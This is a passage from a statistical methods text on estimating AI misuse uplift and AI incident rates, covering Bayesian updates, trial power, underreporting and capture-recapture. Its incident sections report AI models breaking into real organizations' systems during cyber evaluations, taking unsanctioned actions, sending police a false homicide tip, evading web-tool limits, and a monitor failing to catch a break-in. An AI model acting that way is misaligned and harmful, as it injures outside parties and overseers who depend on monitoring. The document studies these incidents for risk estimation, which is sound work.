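|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 8 | 65% | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 11% |
| 1 to 4 | 32% | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.6 | 20% |
| 1.5 to 2.7 | 8% | 1.9 | 1.4 to 2.5 | 34% |

All three priors gave a 50% chance of at least a doubling. The updated medians range from 1.1 to 1.9, so experts who were confident beforehand still disagree with those who were not. The upper limits are almost the same, so the trial narrows the disagreement about how large the uplift could be more than the disagreement about whether there is any.

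An analyst could use the pooled estimate instead, which would update the middle prior to a median of 1.6 with a range of 1.0 to 2.4. Using both estimates would be wrong because they come from the same participants.

The forecasters reacted mildly. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

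### Relative and absolute uplift

The same trial can be weak evidence on one question and strong evidence on another. Doubling a success rate of 6.6% adds 6.6 percentage points, or about five successes in a group of 77. On the log scale, a doubling lies 1.5 standard errors from the observed ratio, so the trial is only weak evidence against it.

An absolute gain of 10 percentage points, however, is improbable. The observed difference was −1.4 points with a standard error of 3.8, so a gain of 10 points lies about three standard errors away. The standard error is itself uncertain with so few successes, but a more careful test, which recalculates it assuming a true gain of 10 points, still puts the distance at 2.5 standard errors.

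The situation is reversed for cell culture. The absolute gain could be as large as 28 points, but the 95% interval for the ratio ends at 1.62, well below a doubling, partly because a success rate of 55% can't double.

An analyst therefore has to know which quantity the risk model uses. If a node is the success rate with AI, the trial changes it greatly. Suppose the prior for that rate is beta(2.7, 7.3), which has a mean of 27% and the weight of ten people. After four successes among 77 people, the mean falls to 7.7%. If the node is a multiplier on a baseline, the trial is much less informative, as the earlier update showed.

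If the experts are surer of the ratio than of the two rates, the analyst should put one prior on the baseline and another on the ratio. Updating the two rates separately and then dividing discards what the experts believed about the ratio, because two separate vague priors imply a very vague prior for it. For example, a baseline prior with the weight of ten people has its mean fall from 12% to 7.2%, and dividing 7.7% by 7.2% gives a ratio of 1.07 instead of 1.5.

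Of the groups that forecast the success rates, virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%. But the virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3, which was closer to the actual relative uplift than the superforecasters' ratio of 2. These are ratios of group medians, which may differ from the ratios individual forecasters expected.

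### What a null result is worth

The power of a trial is the chance that it finds a significant difference if an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to have 90% power, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. If the true success rate is 6.6% without AI and 13.2% with it, the power is about 29% for the exact test they used and 39% by the usual approximate formula. They give 36% for a doubling of the odds, a slightly smaller effect. To detect a doubling from this baseline with 90% power, a trial would need about 350 people in each group.

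A trial this size would therefore miss a real doubling about 70% of the time, so the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Suppose an analyst considers a doubling and no effect equally likely. The exact test would show no significant difference in about 98% of such trials if AI has no effect, and in about 71% if AI doubles success. An analyst who learns only that the difference was not significant should therefore lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to 42%. An analyst who sees the actual counts should lower it from 50% to about 28%, because those counts are about two and a half times as probable with no effect as with a doubling. Analysts should therefore update on the estimate and its interval, not on whether the result was significant.

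A trial can support a claim that uplift is small, but only relative to a stated limit. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests, which check whether the data exclude effects beyond a limit chosen in advance. For the trial's main outcome, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bounds are a ratio of about 2.2 and an absolute gain of about 5 points. The trial would therefore pass a test with a limit of fivefold uplift or 10 points, but fail one with a limit of twofold uplift.

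Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, and ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety. Their example is a fivefold uplift. Detecting that with 95% power from a baseline of 6.6% takes only about 47 people per group, so the trial was large enough by that standard. The choice of fivefold as the threshold can't be settled statistically because it depends on harm.

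Another of their proposals is to treat the uplift ratio as infinite when nobody succeeds without AI, and to take this as a sign that AI has created a new capability. This works poorly with sparse data. If 2% of people could succeed unaided, a control group of 76 would still have no successes 22% of the time, and a single chance success in the AI group would then be mistaken for a new capability. A Bayesian estimate avoids this problem because the prior keeps the estimated unaided success rate above zero.

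### Why significant results exaggerate

Small trials can also mislead when they find an effect, by exaggerating it. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for a significant difference, a ratio of 2.6. A true doubling would therefore have reached significance only if chance made it look larger. If AI doubled the success rate and many teams ran this trial, 29% would find a significant difference, and the median ratio among those teams would be about 3.7.

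A prior protects against much of this exaggeration when the analyst sees every trial. After 13 successes against five, the prior with a median of 2 would rise only to 2.2. It gives much less protection when significant trials are the only ones published, because the likelihood must then include the chance of publication:

likelihood of a published result = p(result | uplift) / p(publication | uplift)

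The result of 13 against five is about five or six times as probable if the true effect is a doubling as it is if there is no effect. But a doubling also makes a trial about 14 times as likely to reach significance, and thus be published (29% against 2%). After correcting for this selection, the barely significant result favors no effect by roughly two to one. A result well past the significance threshold would still favor an effect.

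In AI safety, publication bias could also favor null results. A developer has a commercial interest in publishing null results before a release, and strong positive results may stay secret because of worries about misuse. If AI doubled the success rate and teams published only the trials without a significant difference, the median published ratio would be about 1.7. Pooling more published trials would make the estimate more precise without removing either bias. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes run a secure register of planned trials. Analysts with access could then see how many trials never reported a result.

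### Other uplift studies

The first controlled studies looked at written plans. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students and found small gains that were not statistically significant. RAND, a research organization, compared teams planning a biological attack with and without AI, but it had only 15 teams and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.64). These studies are mostly of historical interest because the models date from 2023.

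A much larger study of written plans comes from Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In each area, one group worked without AI, another worked with it, and a third wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The team required a gain of at least 10% of the rating scale that was significant for both new and revised plans after correcting for the number of comparisons. Only the radiological area met this standard.

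The strict standard makes the other three results hard to interpret. Suppose a comparison has 80% power before correction. Correcting for 20 comparisons reduces this to 41%, and requiring two such results reduces it to 17% if they are independent. The two results here aren't fully independent because they share some participants, but the study could still easily have missed moderate effects. Low power also means that the radiological gain is probably somewhat exaggerated. After Amazon added safeguards, a repeat test no longer found uplift above the threshold, but this is limited evidence that the safeguards worked because the test would often miss a real effect.

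Studies of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects than the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems and reported that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The figure is probably an odds ratio, because accuracy rose roughly 3.5 times, from about 5% to a little over 17%. Ten novices worked on most of the problem sets, so much of the evidence comes from very few people. AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, which suggests that the study partly measured how well people pass on the AI's answers.

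The gap between 3.5 and the laboratory trial's 1.42 is more than two standard errors, so chance alone probably does not explain it. More plausibly, AI helps more with questions than with manual work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws the same contrast. Planning lies between the two. The UK AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A risk model should therefore have separate nodes for planning and laboratory work, each with its own evidence.

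Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices planned with the company's model Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not significant, and the company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't show this, because nobody worked without AI. It is also a weak comparison of the two models, because a trial with ten people per group has 80% power only for very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

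There is even less evidence on cyberattacks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one main participant, a systems engineer without hacking experience who used an AI tool, with people who had entered a hacking competition and rated their own expertise. The participant solved several of the challenges, which shows that such a result is possible. But with only one person, we can't tell how much was due to the tool and how much to the engineer's own ability. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on a RAND uplift study of cyberattacks in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They recommend a shared database that links AI misuse to malicious cyber activity, which would help analysts check whether uplift in experiments carries over to real crime.

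### From tested models to current ones

The AI models tested in a trial are usually out of date by the time the results are published. METR, an AI evaluation organization whose researcher helped lead the laboratory trial, notes that four new frontier models came out during that trial (METR 2026). The participants also differ from the people a risk model describes, who may have more training, stronger motives and more time than the trial's eight weeks.

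An analyst can treat these differences as additional variance. If θ is the log risk ratio for current models and real users, the trial's estimate y has the distribution

y ~ Normal(θ, √(s² + τ²))

where s is the standard error and τ, as with test scores, is the typical gap to the real situation. A τ of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of 1.6. The table applies this to the prior with a median of 2 and a range of 1 to 4. The last column assumes a trial ten times as large with the same success rates.

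| τ | After the trial of 153 people | After a trial of 1,530 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.6) | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.2) |
| 0.5 | 1.6 (0.9 to 3.0) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| 1 | 1.8 (0.9 to 3.5) | 1.7 (0.9 to 3.3) |

With τ = 1, recruiting ten times as many participants hardly changes the estimate, so money for a larger trial would be better spent on a newer or more relevant one. The same adjustment lets an analyst use the computer-based study for a laboratory node. Without the adjustment, the study's ratio of 3.5 would raise the median from 2 to about 3, but with τ = 1 it would raise it only to about 2.2.

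If the sources of difference are independent, their variances add. If τ is 0.5 for newer models, 0.3 for other users and 0.3 for a longer period, the total τ is √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.09), or 0.66. The trial's weight then falls from 32% to 18%.

There is evidence that uplift has risen with newer models, which extra variance alone doesn't capture because it treats a rise and a fall as equally likely. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analyzed the trial's chat records and notebooks and found that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made the right choices at a planning step, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a workable plan. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on part could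 be as high as 41% rather than 21%.

If newer models had corrected only these mistakes, and 41% of the 60 people who reached this step had then succeeded, the AI group would have had 25 successes instead of 12, and the risk ratio for the task would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.8. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at the hands-on work. But newer models may help with the hands-on work too.

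When experts gave their estimates for the tested models, the analyst should update those estimates first and then apply the expected change in uplift between the tested and current models. Suppose current models multiply uplift by 1.5, with τ = 0.5 for the uncertainty. Without the trial, the estimate for current models would be 2 × 1.5, or 3. With the trial, it is about 2.2, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 6.1. The null result lowers the estimate by about a quarter but leaves a substantial chance of large uplift.

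Forecasters expect slower change. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They had seen each other's forecasts, so their agreement adds little evidence. They had also just overestimated AI's effect in this trial, which may have made them cautious. On benchmarks, however, forecasters have more often underestimated AI's progress.

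It is less clear how AI affects other users or what its effect is over longer periods. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the laboratory trial, prior biology experience didn't noticeably change the effect of AI on cell culture, but nearly all participants had very little experience. Many also used AI in a limited way, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

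More time could shrink relative uplift on easier tasks. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture after 31 days, compared with 45 days for the control group. If AI mainly saves time, the control group would eventually catch up. On the hardest tasks, more time could instead increase relative uplift by letting the AI group turn its partial progress into success.

To avoid running a trial for every new model, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores. The regression would estimate the expected change in uplift from model to model, but fitting it requires more trials than it has coefficients. METR proposes about two in-depth trials a year. After five comparable trials, the 95% interval for τ would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times its estimated value, even if each trial measured uplift exactly.

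Including an older and a newer model in the same trial would measure the change in uplift faster. METR says the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but most of the costs are fixed, so adding a model is fairly inexpensive. Each group would still need enough people, because at success rates near 6%, comparing two AI models would be as imprecise as comparing AI with the internet alone. Partial progress is a more sensitive measure, since far more people reach the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, with an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A risk model would also need an estimate of how often partial progress leads to success.

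## Estimating incident rates when many incidents go unreported

Evaluations and uplift trials record every outcome, including the uneventful ones. A real incident enters the record only if someone notices it and makes it public, so there may be far more incidents than reports. Let incidents occur at a rate λ over an exposure t, and let each have the same chance r, the reporting probability, of ending up in the analyst's count. If the incidents are independent, the number of reports x follows

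x ~ Poisson(λ × t × r)

To derive this, the analyst adds up all the ways of getting x reports. The true number of incidents z is Poisson with mean λt, and the number reported out of z is binomial:

P(x) = Σ [e^(−λt) × (λt)ᶻ / z!] × [z! / (x! (z − x)!)] × rˣ × (1 − r)^(z−x) = e^(−λtr) × (λtr)ˣ / x!

where the sum runs over every z from x upward.

The distribution of reported incidents depends only on the product of the incident rate and the reporting probability. Eight incidents a year with 50% reporting and 40 a year with 10% reporting both give four reports on average, and the chance of exactly four is 19.5% either way. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) notes that such counts are always consistent with perfect reporting. Any conclusion about the true rate therefore depends on the analyst's prior beliefs about reporting.

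### Four reports in one year

If r is known, the gamma update stays the same except that the exposure t is multiplied by r, so a gamma(α, β) prior becomes gamma(α + x, β + rt). The table shows what four reports in one year imply under the Jeffreys prior.

| Reporting probability | Mean estimate of incidents per year | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 | 1.7 to 8.5 |
| 50% | 9 | 3.3 to 17 |
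| 10% | 45 | 17 to 85 |
| Unknown, 10% to 50% | 20 | 5 to 49 |

The last row gives every reporting probability r between 10% and 50% the same prior weight. More reports would narrow the resulting interval for the incident rate, but not indefinitely. With 400 reports instead of four, the interval would run from about 850 to 3,600 incidents per year, and most of that width would come from uncertainty about r.

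The lower end of the range for r matters most. With a flat prior for r between a and b, and the Jeffreys prior for the rate, the mean estimate is

(x + 0.5) / (t × √(a × b))

so lowering a from 10% to 1% raises the estimate from 20 to 64 incidents per year. At a = 0 the estimate is infinite. Bradshaw and Blei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, cite a 1998 proof of this result. An analyst who tries to be neutral by allowing any reporting probability from 0% to 100% gets no usable answer.

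Bradshaw and Blei faced the same problem with the crime statistics that US colleges have to publish. The number of reported assaults grew by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, while the number of students hardly changed. This could mean more assaults or more willingness to report them. To separate the two, they took their priors from a national survey that asks people about crimes, including crimes they didn't report to the police. Their results suggest that reporting improved.

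No comparable survey exists for AI incidents, but an audit could serve the same purpose. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) describes adding a set of completely reported observations, for which r is known to be 1. A company could review a random sample of its AI agents' work in full. If the review found 20 incidents, three of which the normal process had reported, a Jeffreys prior would give a reporting probability of 17%, with a 90% interval of about 5% to 31%. Even this small audit would be more informative about r than any number of additional reports.

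Adding explanatory variables is riskier. The same paper shows that an analyst can't determine from the model alone whether a variable affects the events or their reporting. If AI incident reports rise with the number of news articles about AI, the analyst has to use other knowledge to decide whether journalists are finding a larger share of incidents or AI use is causing more of them.

### When there are no reports

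The chance of zero reports is e^(−λtr), where λ is the incident rate, t is the observation time and r is the fraction of incidents reported. If every incident is reported, a year without reports rules out rates above about three per year with 95% confidence. If only some are reported, this limit is divided by r, so it doubles when half of incidents go unreported. The last column of the table shows how a year without reports changes an expert's estimate of four incidents per year, expressed as a gamma(2, 0.5) prior.

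| Reporting probability | Upper limit on incidents per year | Expert's updated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 30 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 300 | 3.9 |

If only 10% of incidents are reported, a year with no reports provides about as much evidence as five weeks of complete records with no incidents. If the reporting rate r could be anywhere between 10% and 50%, the expert's estimate falls to 2.7. The average estimate of r also falls, from 30% to 27%, because a year without reports is more likely when reporting is poor.

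### How incidents drop out of the record

Experts may find it hard to estimate r directly. It helps to split it into four conditional probabilities:

r = P(detected) × P(recognized, if detected) × P(disclosed, if recognized) × P(entered in a database, if disclosed)

Several cases from 2026 show how incidents can be lost at each step.

Anthropic's detection of incidents was weak until the summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it did some real-time monitoring of high-risk evaluations, but otherwise generally ran automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of transcripts. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our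 cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The earliest was in April. Two of the three organizations could be reached, and neither had noticed anything.

The review also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. Without OpenAI's disclosure, all four might have stayed unknown for much longer. Companies therefore don't detect incidents independently of each other, and a sudden increase in reports may reflect more searching rather than more incidents.

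An organization may also detect an event without recognizing it as an incident of the relevant kind. In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Google did not disclose this at the time because it didn't consider the behavior misaligned, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), which relays press reports. In July, Anthropic described its own three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it judged that they involved misalignment. A count of misalignment incidents would have risen from zero to at least three without any new event.

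Disclosure can depend on outside pressure. Google confirmed the break-ins in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. Google had told the three affected companies, so a count based on victims' reports could have included the case months before one based on public statements.

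The final step, entry in a database, depends on the database's sources and definitions. Editors have to decide, for example, whether Anthropic's July announcement is one incident, three, or six.

Splitting r this way often gives a lower figure than people expect, even when none of the four probabilities looks alarmingly low. If each has a 90% range of 30% to 80%, and their errors are independent and roughly lognormal, r has a median of about 6% and a 90% range of 2% to 15%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, because the same secretive organizations do badly at every step, the range widens to between 1% and 41%.

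Measurements in medicine suggest that such low figures are realistic. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared reported side effects with more complete counts. In the median study, 94% went unreported. At that rate, four reports in a year would imply about 75 incidents. The inspector general of the US health department found in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of events that harmed Medicare patients, mainly because staff often didn't recognize an event as one they should report.

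Better reporting can also create a false upward trend in incidents. In a 2009 study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Dolbeer estimated that the share of bird strikes reported at larger airports had risen from about 20% in the early 1990s to 39% in 2004–2008. Even if the number of strikes had stayed constant, reports would have nearly doubled. These figures are a better basis for a prior on r than the assumption that most incidents become public, though they don't carry over directly to AI.

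### Incident databases and reporting laws

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group the reports about one event into a single incident. Since 2023, the OECD has run an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and classify news articles from around the world. Both are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, but their counts depend on press coverage. Neither records how much people used the AI systems involved, so an analyst has to find exposure data elsewhere.

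Reporting laws could fill part of the gap for serious events.

| Rule | Who must report | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
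| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California's law took effect in January 2026. The EU act set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for these systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. An analyst who uses the resulting counts needs to know when the duty began to cover each kind of system, because otherwise a widening of the law will look like a rise in incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, under Article 55, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

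The legal thresholds would exclude many events that matter to a risk modeler. The break-ins at Anthropic apparently injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, so the break-ins probably do not meet California's definition. Article 73 covers systems on the market, not models being tested before release. California will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027, but these may give a more complete count of the most serious events.

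The deadlines also begin only when a company learns of an incident. For example, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), and told the police about ten days after that, on October 7 or 8. A 15-day limit on reporting would not have shortened the delay. The police couldn't have reported the incident either, because their website had marked the tip as spam and nobody had forwarded it to them, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains.

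### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of a later catch have marks. Analysts can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to two lists of incidents. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ incidents and share m, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, list A has 60 incidents, list B has 40, and 12 are on both. List A contains 12 of B's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there are 60/0.3, or 200. The two lists together contain only 88, so 112 are missing from both. Chapman's version of the formula works better for small counts and remains finite when the lists don't overlap:

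N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

It gives 191 here, with a standard error of 38.

The method assumes that an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Lists that draw on the same news stories violate this assumption. Suppose there are 200 incidents, but newspapers cover only 80 of them. List A includes 60 of the 80, and list B independently includes 40. They will share about 30, and the formula gives 60 × 40/30, or 80. That is a good estimate of the number of incidents in the news, but it leaves out the other 120. A comparison of the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor would have this flaw.

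Differences in how likely incidents are to be listed cause a similar error, even when the lists have separate sources. If half of the 200 incidents are conspicuous and have an 80% chance of appearing on each list, while the rest have a 10% chance, the estimate is only about 125. If the analyst fails to notice that two differently worded entries describe the same event, m is too small and the estimate is too high instead.

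Anthropic's searches are a small example. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. With three incidents from the original review, four from the wider search and three on both lists, either formula gives an estimated total of four.

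Finding all four known incidents is only somewhat reassuring, because at 95% confidence the detection rate could still be as low as 47% (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The searches also looked for similar signs, so they could have missed the same incidents. Some newer monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5 because that reasoning led them to classify the model's surroundings as simulated. A better second list would come from a different source, such as the testing firm's network logs or complaints from outside organizations.

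### Late reports and shared causes

Recent periods look safer than they were because many reports have yet to arrive. The police tip took 83 days to become public, Google's break-ins about four months, and Anthropic's January incident about eight. If incidents occur at a constant rate and delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of D, the expected share of incidents from the last T months that is already public is

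1 − (D/T) × (1 − e^(−T/D))

before allowing for incidents that never become public. With a mean delay of four months, the share is 68% for the past year but only 30% for the past three months. An analyst should multiply r by this share. The mean delay is itself easy to underestimate, because incidents with the longest delays are not yet in the data.

A different correction is necessary when several incidents have one cause. Anthropic's four break-ins occurred in seven runs, and four of those runs attacked the same organization in the same evaluation. If a cause i produces kᵢ events, a rough measure of the number of independent events is

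(Σ kᵢ)² / Σ kᵢ²

For groups of four, one, one and one, this is 49/19, or 2.6. Counting seven independent events would make the estimate much too precise.

Even 2.6 may be too high. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in evaluations built by the same partner, and the three in the July report involved the testing firm Irregular. Irregular also ran Google's test and, according to Bot Mutiny, was involved in similar incidents at Meta and OpenAI. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) relays Irregular's explanation that the name of a fictional company matched a real internet domain and that some test environments had internet access by mistake. If one such set of errors caused most of the disclosed incidents, they amount to about one observation of how often a testing firm makes such errors. With a Jeffreys prior, the relative spread of that rate is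 0.82 after one event and 0.37 after seven.

It is better to model the steps separately, with one node for how often a test environment is open to the internet and another for how often a model then attacks a real target. The disclosures provide little evidence about the first rate, but repeated tests can help estimate the second. In a simulated version of one incident, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. It is uncertain whether those percentages hold outside a simulation.

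### What the 2026 incidents can inform

Before using any of these cases in an update, the analyst has to state which rate they measure and over what exposure.

| Record | Events | Exposure | What it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 | 9 runs with unsanctioned actions | 43 runs | Chance per run with internet access and without cyber safeguards |
| Anthropic's first review | 3 break-ins in 6 runs | 141,006 evaluation runs | Break-ins per run across many cyber evaluations |
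| Anthropic's wider search | 4 break-ins in 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | Mainly how complete the first review was |
| Google's test in May | 3 break-ins in 3 runs | Requires the total number of runs | No rate without that total |
| Claude's actions on real websites | Cases in four categories | Requires the number of runs with live web access | Kinds of behavior, but no rate without that number |

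The UK AI Security Institute's test gives the clearest rate because the number of runs is known and somebody examined the results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. With a Jeffreys prior, the estimated rate is 22% per run (90% interval: 12% to 32%). This estimate applies only to one model in one kind of hacking exercise.

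By contrast, six of 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, almost 5,000 times lower. The models and tasks differ, but much of the gap probably comes from exposure to real targets. Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 runs, but in most of them it may never have reached a real target. Dividing by all 481 million transcripts would give one incident per 120 million, which is even less meaningful because those transcripts include training environments, evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs of subagents (helper agents that work on part of a task). For a node such as the chance that an agent attacks a real system when it can reach one, the right denominator is the number of runs in which it could reach one, and the 43 runs come much closer to that.

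For the website cases, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic considers these significantly less severe than the break-ins. Counting them with the break-ins would raise the incident rate and lower the average harm per incident. A risk model that multiplies rate by average harm should therefore keep separate counts by severity, each with its own reporting probability, since minor events are presumably easier to overlook.

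None of these records measures how often criminals misuse AI, and they are weak evidence about ordinary use. The break-ins happened while models without their usual cyber safeguards were following instructions to hack. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use and found that the safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. Although this is the developer's own assessment, it is a good reason not to apply a rate of 22% per run to customers' agents.

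Incident reports from before and after the middle of 2026 are also not directly comparable. Anthropic says that after the July incidents it introduced monitors that can stop a run in real time and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. In October it switched off live internet access for internal evaluations. These changes should lower the true rate and raise the chance of detection. If the rate halved while the reporting probability rose from 20% to 80%, reports would double. An analyst should therefore use separate values of λ and r for the periods before and after the changes.

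## When the prior dominates the data

Even a complete record of incidents may contain too little data to change an expert's estimate much. With a conjugate prior, the updated estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate. The prior mean is weighted in proportion to the prior's effective sample size (β for a gamma prior, a + b for a beta prior), and the observed rate in proportion to the new exposure. An analyst can therefore calculate the weights before collecting any data. A prior equivalent to 60 years of observation keeps 95% of the weight after three more years, however many incidents occur in that time.

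### How much data a prior is worth

A lognormal prior has no parameter that directly gives its sample size. Morita, Thall and Müller proposed a more general definition in 2008, which Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, compare with several others. It uses the curvature of the distribution's logarithm, because a sharply curved peak pins down a value more precisely than a flat one:

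1. Take a very vague prior with the same mean as the real prior.
2. Calculate how curved its posterior would be at that mean after m typical observations.
3. Choose the m that makes this curvature equal to the real prior's.

For gamma and beta priors, this gives the usual β and a + b. For other priors, the definitions can disagree widely. Neuenschwander and colleagues give the example of a Student's t prior with three degrees of freedom. A normal prior with the same scale would be worth 100 observations. The t prior is worth 133 by Morita, Thall and Müller's definition, 33 by a comparison of variances, and 67 by Neuenschwander and colleagues' own definition, which averages the curvature over the whole prior instead of measuring it at one point. They prefer their definition because, after N new observations, the expected effective sample size equals the prior's plus N. The other definitions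 they tested do not have this property.

Statisticians have not settled on one definition of effective sample size. *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability* (2025) proposes another, and *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) works out several of them for networks of correlated variables. An effective sample size therefore means little unless the analyst names the definition used.

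### The risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker

Righetti's bioterrorism model is a good test of what direct observation can achieve. It estimates the yearly chance that one person or a very small group makes and releases a virus that kills at least 10,000 people. The table shows the model's values without advanced AI for three groups of people who could afford the equipment.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
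|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could also get past screening, police and other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Multiplying down the columns and adding the results gives about 0.16% per year. Righetti's simulation, which draws each value from a range, gives 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. Adding a sixth quantity to the estimate, deaths per epidemic, which averages 2.5 million, gives about 2,000 expected deaths per year. The eleven reviewers' typical answer was 0.1%, with a range of 0.01% to 1%.

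A lognormal distribution fitted to Righetti's range has a median of 0.17% and a σ of 1.29. Expected harm depends on the mean, which is 0.39%, more than twice the headline figure. A gamma distribution with the same mean and variance has α = 0.23 and β = 60 years, so halving the estimate would take another 60 years without such an epidemic. With the lognormal itself, it would take about 130 years.

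| Further years without an epidemic | Mean with the gamma prior | Mean with the lognormal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.34% |
| 60 | 0.19% | 0.25% |
| 130 | 0.12% | 0.19% |

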